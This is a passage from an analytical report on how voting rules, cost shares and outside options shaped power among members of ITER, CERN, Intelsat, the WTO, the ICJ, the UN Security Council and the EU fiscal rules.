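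Europe owned its Gateway modules, as it owns its laboratory on the Space Station. But nobody depended on the modules yet, and Europe could not use them as planned unless the United States built the rest. Ownership protects a partner much better once its part is in use. Before then, the money a partner has spent may even weaken its position, because the partner will accept worse terms to avoid wasting the work.

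The partners can respond by improving their alternatives. Aschbacher called for more European independence in space, asking, "Do we pilot, or are we merely passengers?" (Jones, 2026, *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*). Independence would take many years and a lot of money. Meanwhile, the United States plans to replace the Space Station with a privately owned outpost, according to Aviation Week's *NASA’s Future In Low Earth Orbit Is Riding On Commercial Stations*. If the other governments only rent space there, they will have customers' rights instead of the owners' rights they have now.

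### ITER: a large payer without a veto

ITER's members are Euratom, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), they agreed that Euratom would pay 5/11 (about 45%) of the construction costs and each of the others 1/11 (about 9%). They could add a reserve of 10%, split the same way, if all of them agreed.

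Euratom pays nearly half of ITER's construction costs, but it cannot pass or block a decision alone when the ITER Council takes a weighted vote. During construction Euratom has three votes and the other six members have one each. A decision needs six of the nine votes, so Euratom needs at least three other members to pass it and at least one to block it. At the IMF, by contrast, the United States can block major changes alone with a sixth of the votes.

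When the ITER reactor is running, Euratom will pay 34% of the costs and have six of 20 votes. Decisions will then need 11 votes from at least four members. The Commission says the system was designed to reflect contributions "without giving a predominant position to a single Member".

The ITER Agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), requires unanimity instead of a weighted vote for the most important decisions, which are choosing the Director-General, setting the total budget, changing the cost shares and admitting a new member. India has the same veto as Euratom, although Euratom pays five times as much. Euratom's one special right as host is that decisions about safety, licensing and the environment need its agreement.

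Euratom, ITER's host and largest payer, also gave up its right to leave. Any other member can give notice to leave once the agreement has been in force for ten years, though it still owes its share of construction. In Stone's theory, the leading state gains leverage from a good outside option, but Euratom has no right to take one.

The United States has no special position in ITER. It helped design the reactor in the 1990s, but Congress ended its participation in 1998. The other partners continued without it and began negotiating over construction in 2001. When the United States rejoined in 2003, it accepted the same share and single vote as South Korea. It can still cause delays by withholding money. Congress provided almost nothing for ITER in the 2008 budget, which delayed American work but did not stop the project.

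### The bargain over the site

By December 2003 ITER's members were deadlocked over where to build the reactor. Europe wanted Cadarache in France, and Japan wanted its own site at Rokkasho. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while Russia and China supported Europe. In November 2004 EU ministers said they were prepared to go ahead at Cadarache without Japan if necessary.

ITER's members chose Cadarache as the site in June 2005, but Europe had to make concessions to get Japan's agreement. It promised to support a Japanese Director-General and to let Japan have more of the staff than its 10% contribution would justify. It also transferred work worth about 10% of the construction costs to Japanese suppliers while still paying for it. Together with the work from Japan's own contribution, Japanese industry could expect nearly a fifth of the total, while Japan paid about a tenth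 of the cost. Europe and Japan also each put €339 million into joint fusion research in Japan.

Europe got what it most wanted, the reactor, even though the United States had backed Japan's site. Its threat to go ahead without Japan probably helped, although carrying it out would have raised the remaining members' costs and deprived the project of Japanese expertise. Europe also kept its promise to back a Japanese Director-General. The first two were Japanese, and a European did not take over until 2015.

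### What spreading the work did to control

Members supply more than 80% of ITER's construction resources as components and staff instead of cash. The Commission describes about 90 work packages divided among the seven members. Each member has a national agency (for Euratom, a European one) that signs contracts with manufacturers and delivers the finished parts to Cadarache.

ITER's members divided the work on some components very finely, because each wanted its industry to learn how to make the difficult parts of a fusion reactor. Six of the seven members produced superconducting material for one set of large magnets. Europe and South Korea shared the nine sections of the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. As a result, no member can finish the reactor alone, and several can delay all the others.

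Euratom would have been much more powerful if it had collected all the cash and placed the contracts itself. But spreading the work among the members also weakened the managers at Cadarache. The Director-General is responsible for the quality of the parts but usually has no contract with the companies making them. If the central team changes a design, a national agency may have to renegotiate its contract and find the extra money, so it has good reason to resist. The Council can move work from one member to another only if the members involved agree.

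An independent assessment of ITER's management in 2013 was so critical that the members replaced the Director-General earlier than planned. Bernard Bigot, who took over in 2015, asked for more authority over the national agencies and a central fund to pay for design changes, and the members agreed to both. The reactor was originally due to start in 2016, but in 2024 its managers proposed beginning research in 2034.

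Divided procurement caused only part of the delay. Nobody had built a reactor like this before, the design was unfinished when construction began, and some large components arrived with defects. But divided procurement made these problems harder to fix, because the managers often had to persuade several governments first. The arrangement that stopped Europe from dominating ITER therefore also slowed the project.

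The cost to Europe was also high. A member must deliver any component it promises, even if the price rises. By 2010, the EU's estimate of its construction costs had grown from €2.7 billion to €6.6 billion. The EU paid, partly by taking money from other programmes. It could not leave, and abandoning a half-built reactor on its own territory would have been embarrassing.

### CERN: one state, one vote

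CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote on the Council. Budgets need the approval of two-thirds of the members voting, while many other important decisions need two-thirds of all members. Contributions depend on national income, averaged over three years. The Council can cap the share any member pays towards a programme, or reduce a member's share because of special circumstances.

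Germany pays about a fifth of members' contributions to CERN and has 4% of the votes. If all 25 members vote, 17 can adopt a budget, so in principle the 17 that pay least could outvote the eight that pay most, even though those eight provide most of the money. The Director-General, who runs the laboratory, must not take instructions from any government.

In practice the small members have good reason not to use that power. CERN has no way to make Germany pay, and losing Germany would hurt the laboratory far more than losing any single budget vote. The main penalty for paying late is losing the right to vote, and it applies only when a member owes more than two years' contributions. For Germany, two years' contributions would be about 40% of CERN's annual income from its members.

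### Germany and the budget of the 1990s

Germany used this position twice while CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the collider, but Germany and Britain withheld approval because they thought France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, should pay more. Although the 17 were well over two-thirds of the members, the Council left the vote open. It approved the project in December, after the two host countries offered to pay more.

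In 1996 the German government, short of money after reunification, announced that it planned to cut its payments to CERN by 8% to 9%. Britain then asked for a similar reduction. That December the Council cut all members' contributions by roughly that amount over the following years. CERN had to borrow to build the collider.

Germany had only one of 19 votes, too few to produce this result by itself. It prevailed because the other members needed its money, and because governments that were also trying to save could hardly object to paying less themselves. If Germany had been the only member wanting a cut, the Council might have resisted harder.

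Germany changed how much the members paid but did not take over the scientific programme. In the same month as the cut, the Council approved the complete collider, dropping an earlier plan to build it in two stages. The laboratory opened the collider in 2008 and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

### Who will pay for the next collider?

CERN wants to follow the Large Hadron Collider with the Future Circular Collider, in a tunnel about 91 kilometres long. In May 2026 the laboratory named it the preferred next project in its new strategy, according to Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026). The Council is due to make the final decision in 2028 (Zakon.kz's *"Будущее мировой физики"*).

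The first stage of the collider would cost 15 billion Swiss francs, or about €16 billion. Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* reports that CERN expects its members to pay half and hopes for €3 billion from the EU. Private donors have promised €860 million, which leaves about 4 billion francs to find. Germany supports the collider in principle but objects to using the EU's long-term budget for it.

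CERN hoped the EU would fill a funding gap that its own members were reluctant to fill, but turning to the EU moved part of the decision to a body where Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has more formal power. On CERN's Council, Germany has one vote in 25. The EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every EU government, so Germany can veto the budget as a whole, though not each project in it. Germany is also the largest contributor to that budget, so it would end up paying a good part of the EU's €3 billion.

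Britain is also an obstacle, because it wants to cut its spending on particle physics by 30%. In October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still predicted difficult funding negotiations. It is too early to say whether Germany will get its way, but CERN's managers already have to design a financial plan that Germany can accept. That gives Germany more influence than any other member gets from a single vote.

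### What made the difference

Russia was taking part in all three projects when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but only CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, in 2024. Russia remained a partner in the Space Station and ITER, and delivered one of ITER's large ring magnets in 2022. Its contributions to CERN had been significant, but the laboratory could run without them. The Station could not easily have stayed in orbit without Russian engines, and replacing Russian parts would have delayed ITER further.

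Russia's legal status also made it harder to remove from the Station and ITER than from CERN. It was a full partner in both projects, and the ITER Agreement has no article on expelling a member. At CERN it was only an observer. But full members often supply critical parts, because a country that supplies something essential can insist on full membership.

Members also differed in their ability to proceed alone. The United States could build a space station or a lunar base without Europe, at greater cost, but Europe could not do so without the United States or another space power. At ITER, Europe's alternative was a more expensive reactor with fewer partners. Having that option helped Europe win the site, but it still could not ignore Japan. Germany has leverage at CERN because it can shrink or delay the 91-kilometre collider by paying less, though it could hardly build one by itself.

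Outside competition can also affect what CERN's members decide. China had planned its own collider of about 100 kilometres, but it has put off a decision until 2030 and has shown interest in working on CERN's. If China had gone ahead, CERN's members might have had more reason to hurry, or might have decided that the world did not need two such machines.

Military value probably matters as well. CERN's founders barred it from military work and required it to publish its results, so members had little to lose by sharing them. ITER's members can use its technology only for peaceful purposes, and the United States was willing to build the reactor with both China and Russia. Space technology is much closer to missile technology. The Space Station agreement lets every partner withhold technical data if its national laws forbid the transfer, and for security reasons Congress has kept NASA from working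 with China.

These factors tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The Space Station has the most military value of the three projects, and it is also the one the United States was best able to build alone. The United States might have insisted on leading it for either reason. Russia's case at least suggests that a weaker partner can gain some protection even in a militarily sensitive project, if the others already depend on what it supplies.

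## Did Intelsat's voting rules limit the United States?

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. As at the IMF, members that paid more had more votes, but at Intelsat the United States began with a majority. In 1973 it accepted a cap of 40% on its share of the votes, a rare case of a leading state giving up much of its formal power.

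### Why the United States shared the system

By 1964 six American communications satellites had worked in space, according to NASA, and no other country had launched one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. Comsat, the American company in charge of the project, had raised $200 million from investors, as much as the founders expected the whole system to cost. The United States was therefore well placed to build a system alone, and it chose to share one under little pressure from abroad.

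President Kennedy committed the country to a worldwide communications satellite system in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space. The United States was already ahead in the technology, and the government thought a shared system would win more goodwill in developing countries than one it imposed on them. The likely alternative was a private network built by AT&T, which carried nearly all American overseas calls. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. It also planned to use medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. Either system would need some cooperation from other countries, which had to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to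 reserve radio frequencies.

Congress provided for Comsat in a 1962 law. Telecommunications companies and the general public each got half the shares, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. The US government kept the international negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to want equal votes. It also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc.

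The United States got most of what it wanted. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered all the continents by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It used geostationary satellites, and the Soviet Union's rival network stayed small.

### Who could block a decision

Each member's share of the votes matched its share of the costs, which the founders based on forecasts of telephone traffic. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0%. The Europeans together had 30.5%, including 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%.

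Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, probably a slip for 61.0%. The treaty let new members take up to 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. Starting from 61.0%, the United States could fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, so it was guaranteed a majority. Starting from 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%.

Under the treaty, the governing committee had to seek unanimity, which Forethought says it usually achieved. If it failed, ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast. Fourteen listed matters needed a supermajority equal to the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points. For a few of these, the margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within 60 days.

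| Decision | Votes needed | US alone (61.0) | US with Canada, Australia and Japan (69.5) | Everyone except the US (39.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than 50, if all vote | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The 14 listed matters | 73.5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A few of them, after 60 days | 69.5 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The United States could veto any decision, although the treaty never mentioned a veto. The Europeans could block the listed matters if they stayed united, because the United States and its three counterweights were four points short of the required vote. But Britain, France or Germany alone could supply those points by siding with the United States, as could Italy and Switzerland together.

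After 60 days, the United States needed 8.5 more points to overcome a European block, exactly the total held by Canada, Australia and Japan. All three had to agree; if Japan refused, the United States had to find two points in Europe. Britain's 8.4 points alone would have left the United States a tenth of a point short. Canada, Australia and Japan were also exactly enough for a quorum, so the Europeans could not stop a meeting by staying away.

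This way around a European block applied only to decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, and only for the first satellites and the basic global system planned for 1967. On the other listed matters, including the charges for using the satellites and Comsat's fee for managing them, a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely.

However, the treaty fixed the margins in points, so each new member weakened Europe's position. Once newcomers had about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could get its 12.5 extra points without any European votes if every other member supported it. If newcomers reached the full 17%, their votes alone would be enough. The United States always needed some allies to reach the supermajority, but it had more choice of allies as Intelsat grew.

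### Comsat as manager

Comsat cast the American votes and also managed the system, so it held a majority on the committee that supervised its work. Under the treaty, Comsat drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, evaluated bids and normally chose the contractors. Contracts worth more than $500,000 needed the committee's approval by the 12.5-point margin. Other members could reject Comsat's choice of bidder but could not give the contract to someone else without American votes. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the treaty, and the others had to pay their share of it.

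The treaty required Comsat and the committee to look for the best equipment at the best price. They were to spread work among the members in proportion to their shares only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. As a result, nearly all the work at first went to American firms, which had learned to build satellites partly through government programmes. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reports that suppliers outside the United States got none of the spending on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3% on the second and 6% on the third. On the fourth they got 28% to 37%, which was much closer to the other members' share of the costs.

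The early figures don't show that Comsat favoured American bidders, since European firms had little to offer. But members that paid 39% of the costs were helping American industry to extend its lead. Comsat also did most of Intelsat's research in its own laboratories. Under pressure from other members, it raised the share of this work it contracted out from 13% in 1968 to 50% by 1972.

### The launch conditions for Symphonie

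The United States could also influence what Europeans did outside Intelsat, because Europe had no rocket that could put a satellite into geostationary orbit. In 1965 the United States adopted a policy, quoted by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, of refusing launches and other help for communications satellites "except for use in connection with the single global system".

Two years later France and West Germany agreed to build two satellites called Symphonie. According to the CIA, they wanted to catch up with American technology, win more Intelsat contracts and avoid a minor role in satellite communications. They presented Symphonie as an experiment, but said unofficially that they hoped it would lead to a working system. In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA to launch the satellites. The Commission says NASA turned them down. Other evidence suggests that NASA offered to launch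 the satellites for a fee if they remained experimental and any later commercial use followed Intelsat's rules, and that the directors took this as a refusal. They decided to wait for a European rocket, Europa II.

American officials knew the policy looked unfair. Canada wanted a launch for its own domestic satellite, and a memo in the National Archives predicted that the French and Germans would accuse the Canadians and Americans of having "rigged the rules".

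By 1970 the US government also wanted European money for the space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. That October U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, offered to launch European satellites unless Intelsat found against them, regardless of how the United States voted. Under the draft of Intelsat's new agreement, a finding against a satellite needed a two-thirds majority in an assembly where each country had one vote. If all 77 members voted, 52 would have had to oppose a satellite to stop it.

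Comsat complained in December. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson (1971) replied that the United States would now treat the lack of a two-thirds vote in favour as an unfavourable finding. The Europeans therefore needed 52 members to support them, whereas before they had needed only 26 not to oppose them. Johnson thought there was "only the remotest possibility" of getting that many if the United States objected. An editorial note suggests that Comsat's president had supplied much of the letter's wording.

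This gave Intelsat's assembly more power than the new agreement did. Under the agreement, the assembly's findings on separate systems were only recommendations, but a member that needed an American rocket could not ignore a finding if the United States treated it as binding. Some American officials were uncomfortable with this. NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971), a memo by the agency's deputy head, records that two White House advisers called a later version of the terms a "blatant U.S. veto".

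In September 1971 the United States softened its position. It promised to launch any system that Intelsat recommended, said it expected to launch others that it had supported, and would decide on the rest case by case. It also stopped linking launches to European participation in its space programme. But in June 1972 it said it would not support a European system that reached North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

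Europa II failed in November 1971, and the Europeans later cancelled it. In June 1974 France and West Germany agreed to American terms for Symphonie. They confirmed that the satellites were experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put the satellites into regular service. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes stricter terms, which allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones. NASA launched the satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975.

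The United States thus prevented Symphonie from competing with Intelsat, and it did so without using its votes. But the dispute gave European governments a reason to pay for their own rocket. They approved Ariane in July 1973, and it first flew in 1979.

### Why the United States accepted 40%

The 1964 treaty was interim. It required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and required the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Negotiations lasted until 1971, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

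According to Forethought, the new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. The United States was then providing about 52% of Intelsat's capital. It could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone, and it lost its general veto. Management moved from Comsat to Intelsat itself in a transition that lasted until 1979. Members could also set up regional systems if these were technically compatible with Intelsat's and did not cause Intelsat significant economic harm.

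The promise to renegotiate guaranteed the other members a conference, but not a new agreement. The interim treaty had no expiry date and would stay in force until a new one replaced it. It also required the committee to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. The United States could have rejected every draft and kept its majority, though this would have broken the spirit of a promise to countries whose cooperation the network needed.

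European capability had grown only slightly by then. The CIA attributes the members' acceptance of regional systems to "mounting pressure" from Symphonie's backers, other European countries and Japan. But in December 1970 Symphonie was more than three years behind schedule, its cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and it had no proven rocket. The Europeans could threaten to compete in the future, but they could not yet manage without Intelsat. This threat explains the clause on regional systems better than the cap on votes.

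The United States also had less at stake than in 1964. It had cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and had got what it wanted on those. Forethought says that American negotiators had expected from the start to accept weaker terms later in exchange for early control, and had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. But Comsat and the American space industry still fought to protect Intelsat from competition, and the US delegation argued against regional systems before conceding.

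The promise and the falling stakes together probably explain most of the change. Without the promise, the United States would have had little reason to reopen an agreement that gave it a majority. If the main decisions had still been ahead, it would have had much more reason to stall. Japan and Australia, which it had brought in to balance the Europeans, did not save its majority either. In 1970 they proposed the compromise that became the basis of the new agreement.

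This fits Ikenberry's view that a leading state may bind itself while it is strongest and later keep its word. It doesn't rule out Stone's view, because the United States gave up control only after getting the system it wanted.

In 1984 the United States allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. Intelsat lost more business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American interest in keeping it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

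## When have international bodies ruled against their strongest members?

International bodies sometimes decide against a strong member that objects, as the IMF did when it refused European governments new money for Greece in 2015. The United States, by contrast, agreed to give up its majority at Intelsat in 1973. Courts are the most likely to decide against a strong member over its objections, because governments find it harder to lobby judges in private than to lobby executives.

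A ruling restrains a state only if the state complies. Even then, the state may weaken or leave the body to avoid losing again. The table shows, for six disputes, whether the body ruled against the strong member, whether that member complied, and what it did to the body afterwards.

| Dispute | Decision against the strong member? | Did it comply? | Did it later weaken or leave the body? |
|---|---|---|---|
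| US steel tariffs, World Trade Organization, 2003 | Yes | Yes, within a month | Yes, it disabled the appeals body in 2019 |
| US backing for rebels in Nicaragua, International Court of Justice, 1986 | Yes | No | Yes, it withdrew its general consent to be sued before the judgment |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, International Court of Justice, 2022 | Yes, in an interim order | No | No |
| Iraq war, Security Council, 2003 | The Council withheld approval | The US invaded anyway | No, it went back to the Council within months |
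| French and German deficits, EU, 2003–05 | Partly | Late, and without penalties | Yes, EU governments loosened the rules |
| Shipping emissions plan, International Maritime Organization, 2025–26 | Not yet | Nothing to comply with | The US stayed and fought the plan |

### Why Bush dropped the steel tariffs

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel, to give American steelmakers time to modernise. The EU and seven other members of the World Trade Organization complained, and in July 2003 a WTO panel ruled the tariffs illegal. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, upheld most of that ruling. According to the European Commission, the appeal ruling came on 10 November and the tariffs ended on 4 December, more than a year ahead of schedule.

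The WTO cannot make a member change its laws, but it can let the winner of a dispute raise tariffs on the loser's goods by roughly the amount of trade the winner has lost. ASIL's *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*, a legal commentary written before Bush gave way, predicted that the EU and the other complainants would get this permission if he did not. Permission matters because a government that retaliates without it may be breaking WTO rules, and the other side can then sue or retaliate in turn.

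A government that loses a WTO case cannot block the ruling or the authorisation of retaliation. Both go through unless every member, including the winner, objects. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a losing government could stop a ruling by refusing to join a consensus. That veto ended in 1995 for all members, including the United States.

The EU planned sanctions on $2.2 billion of American goods. The Los Angeles Times' *Steel Tariffs Are Judged Illegal* puts American exports to Europe at $150 billion a year, so the sanctions would have affected about 1.5% of them. The American economy could easily have absorbed that, but the EU aimed at products from electorally important states a year before a presidential election, as The Washington Times (2003) reported in November. EU governments had also approved the list in advance, so Bush knew which exporters would suffer and that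 the sanctions would start in mid-December.

The White House said that the tariffs had "achieved their purpose", according to the Macau Daily Times' *US pulls back from steel trade war*. A commentary in The Washington Times (2003) disputed this, pointing out that the industry expected to lose another 30,000 jobs and that 31 steel companies were still trying to get out of bankruptcy. The timing also suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered, since Bush acted six days before the WTO was due to adopt the ruling. But he had domestic reasons to give way too. The tariffs had raised costs for American companies that use steel, such as makers of car parts, which wanted them gone, and the EU's threat gave these companies allies among exporters.

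Retaliation also worked in a harder case, where Congress had to change a law. In May 2003 the WTO authorised about $4 billion a year in EU sanctions over an American tax break for exporters. In March 2004 the EU imposed tariffs that started at 5% and rose by a percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax break that October.

Small countries have the same right to retaliate as the EU, but it gives them much less power to enforce a ruling. In 2007 the WTO's arbitrators set Antigua and Barbuda's right to retaliate at $21 million a year in a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling. Antigua threatened for years to use this right, but taxing American imports would mostly have hurt its own consumers, and Congress did not change the law.

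The United States also complies selectively when it faces little pressure. The U.S. Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) covers two disputes that the country lost more than twenty years ago, over Japanese steel and a copyright law. The United States has carried out part of the steel ruling. After more than 200 progress reports on each dispute, the administration was still promising to confer with Congress about the rest of that ruling and the copyright ruling.

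### How the United States disabled the appeals body

The United States could not block WTO rulings, but it could block the appointment of the Appellate Body members who decided appeals. They serve four-year terms, and appointing or reappointing one requires a consensus of the WTO's members. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports that Washington has prevented new appointments since 2017. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell to one member, too few to hear an appeal, which requires three.

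In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body for the 102nd time. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States refused again. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also objects to being bound by rules that Congress has not approved. Other members accepted parts of this criticism and offered new guidelines for the judges in 2019, but the United States thought them inadequate.

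This was a use of formal power, because the founders had removed the veto over rulings but left one over appointments. The veto over appointments was enough to undo much of that reform. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a court that has no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal effect. Governments had done this 25 times by September 2026, according to *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (Mail & Guardian, 2026). The United States did it in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

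The WTO's dispute system hasn't collapsed. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who lost the 2012 contest for the World Bank presidency to the American candidate, calls it a myth that dispute settlement no longer functions. Members still file cases, and many losers choose not to appeal. The WTO has also authorised new EU sanctions against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, a news item republished by the Shanghai university SUFE. The EU, China, Brazil and others set up their own appeals arrangement in 2020, but it covers only disputes among participants, and the United States has not joined.

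The United States can now block a WTO ruling by appealing it, which it could not do in 2003. In November 2026, Brazil requested a panel for its latest complaint, about American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States objected, but this can only delay the panel, because a second request succeeds unless every member opposes it. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can appeal, and no judge will hear the appeal. Brazil can still retaliate, but without the WTO's permission.

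The steel ruling alone cannot explain why the United States turned against the Appellate Body, since that happened 14 years later. In between, it lost many other cases, including one over its cotton subsidies. It had also gained a lot from the system, in which it has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member.

### Two rulings that states defied

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has no enforcement tool equivalent to authorised retaliation. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and arming the contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing government. The United States argued that the Court had no authority to hear the case. When the judges disagreed, the United States stopped taking part in the case, and in October 1985 it announced that it was withdrawing its general consent to be sued there.

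On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice decided by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had broken international law by training, arming and financing the contra rebels, according to the Court's summary. Two days earlier the House of Representatives had voted to give the rebels another $100 million, which the administration went on to spend.

The UN Charter lets the winner of a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but it also lets a permanent member that loses in court veto the enforcement. The United States therefore needed no informal power to escape the judgment against it. In October 1986, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a draft calling for "full and immediate compliance", which Security Council Report's *S/18428* lists among American vetoes. The Court's judgments legally bind the five permanent members but depend in practice on their cooperation.

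Nicaragua's claim for compensation also failed. According to the Nicaraguan magazine Envío, the National Assembly passed a law meant to preserve the claim after the government lost the 1990 election. The new government wanted good relations with Washington and needed American aid, so it had the law repealed and, in 1991, dropped the case. Congress had refused further military aid to the contras in 1988, but the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, which had helped fund the contras, probably influenced that decision much more than the Court did.

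Russia defied the Court more quickly. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the invasion of Ukraine, the judges voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The Russian and Chinese judges dissented, and Russia kept fighting. Western governments had already begun to impose sanctions, so the order probably added little to the consequences Russia faced.

The order rested on a narrow legal basis because Ukraine could sue only under the Genocide Convention. Ukraine therefore argued that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide to justify the invasion. In February 2024 the Court decided that it could not rule under that treaty on whether the invasion was legal, although it let a smaller part of the case proceed. Russia had boycotted the first hearing and ignored the order, but it came back to argue that the Court lacked jurisdiction, and largely won the point.

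Whether a great power complies with a ruling may depend on whether the dispute is about trade or war, or on whether the winner can retaliate. The EU, which won on trade, could hurt American exporters, while Nicaragua, which won on the use of force, had no such leverage over the United States. Antigua's case helps to separate the two explanations. It was a trade dispute over online gambling, which was hardly a vital American interest, and the United States still did not comply. This suggests that the winner's ability to retaliate matters even when the stakes are modest.

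### What the war in Iraq cost without the Council's approval

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain withdrew their draft resolution on Iraq when it became clear that the Security Council would not pass it. The invasion began within days. American and British officials argued that earlier resolutions already authorized it.

The refusal did not prevent the war, but it should have made the war more expensive if Stone is right that force costs less with an international organisation's backing.

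The 1991 war against Iraq, which the Council had authorised, offers a rough comparison. It cost about $61 billion, and other governments paid the United States about $54 billion of that. The war that began in 2003 had cost the United States around $800 billion by 2011, and American taxpayers paid nearly all of it. However, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait provided more than half of the foreign money in 1991, because Iraq had threatened one and occupied the other. They had no comparable reason to pay in 2003. The later war also lasted for years, and the Council's approval would not have made it short.

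India's case is more direct. In the summer of 2003 the United States asked India for a division of about 17,000 soldiers to help occupy Iraq. India declined, saying it could consider the request if there were an explicit UN mandate. The Security Council authorised a multinational force that October, but India still sent no troops. The missing mandate may have been partly a polite excuse for avoiding an unpopular war.

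On 1 March 2003, Turkey's parliament refused to let about 62,000 American troops invade Iraq from its territory. The vote was 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 abstentions left the motion three votes short of the required majority. Turkey's constitution requires foreign deployments to be legitimate under international law, so a UN Security Council resolution authorising the war might have changed a few votes, although most Turks opposed the war anyway. Losing the planned northern front was a military setback for the United States, but the Iraqi army still collapsed within weeks.

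American voters also seem to care what the Council decides. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter studied how presidential approval changed during military disputes between 1945 and 2001. When the Council supported the United States, approval rose by up to nine points more than when it did not. But the Council may tend to support interventions that would have been more popular anyway, which would make its effect look larger than it is.

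In May 2003 the United States went back to the Security Council for a resolution that ended the sanctions on Iraq and let the occupying powers use its oil revenue for reconstruction. Oil companies and banks wanted legal certainty, which an American order could not fully provide. The Bush administration was willing to go to war without the Council's authorization, but the evidence suggests that the Council's refusal made the war harder for the United States, though nobody can say by how much.

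### How France and Germany got the rules changed

EU governments had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. France and Germany both broke the limit in 2002 and 2003. The European Commission proposed giving them formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before possible fines. The fines could reach 0.5% of GDP a year, or more than €10 billion for Germany.

The decision was up to the EU's finance ministers. France and Germany could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. On 25 November 2003 the Commission's proposals failed to get the required two-thirds of the weighted votes. The ministers instead suspended the procedure and accepted promises from the two governments. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected.

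The Commission took the ministers to the EU's Court of Justice and won part of its case in July 2004. The Court annulled their decision to suspend the procedure and substitute their own recommendations, because the treaty gave them no power to do that. But it did not require them to adopt the Commission's proposals, and it did not make France or Germany pay anything.

In 2005 the EU's governments changed the rules to give countries more time to correct a deficit and to accept more reasons for having one. By 2006 the French and German deficits were both back below 3% of GDP, and neither country had been fined.

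Their size very likely helped France and Germany escape the old commitment. Portugal had broken the limit before they did, and it raised taxes and cut spending to get back under it. But many economists thought the rule was too rigid for a weak economy, and in 2002 even the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, had called it "stupid". Other governments also expected to need leniency, much as Kleine's theory predicts. All the governments had to agree to the new rules, which applied to small countries too, so France and Germany could not keep the exception for themselves.

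### Leaving 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 31 UN entities and 35 others. The change is smaller than this number suggests because most of them are not independent organisations or treaties, as the legal scholar Jean Galbraith explains in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026). Some are informal forums, and many are offices within the UN, which the United States has not left.

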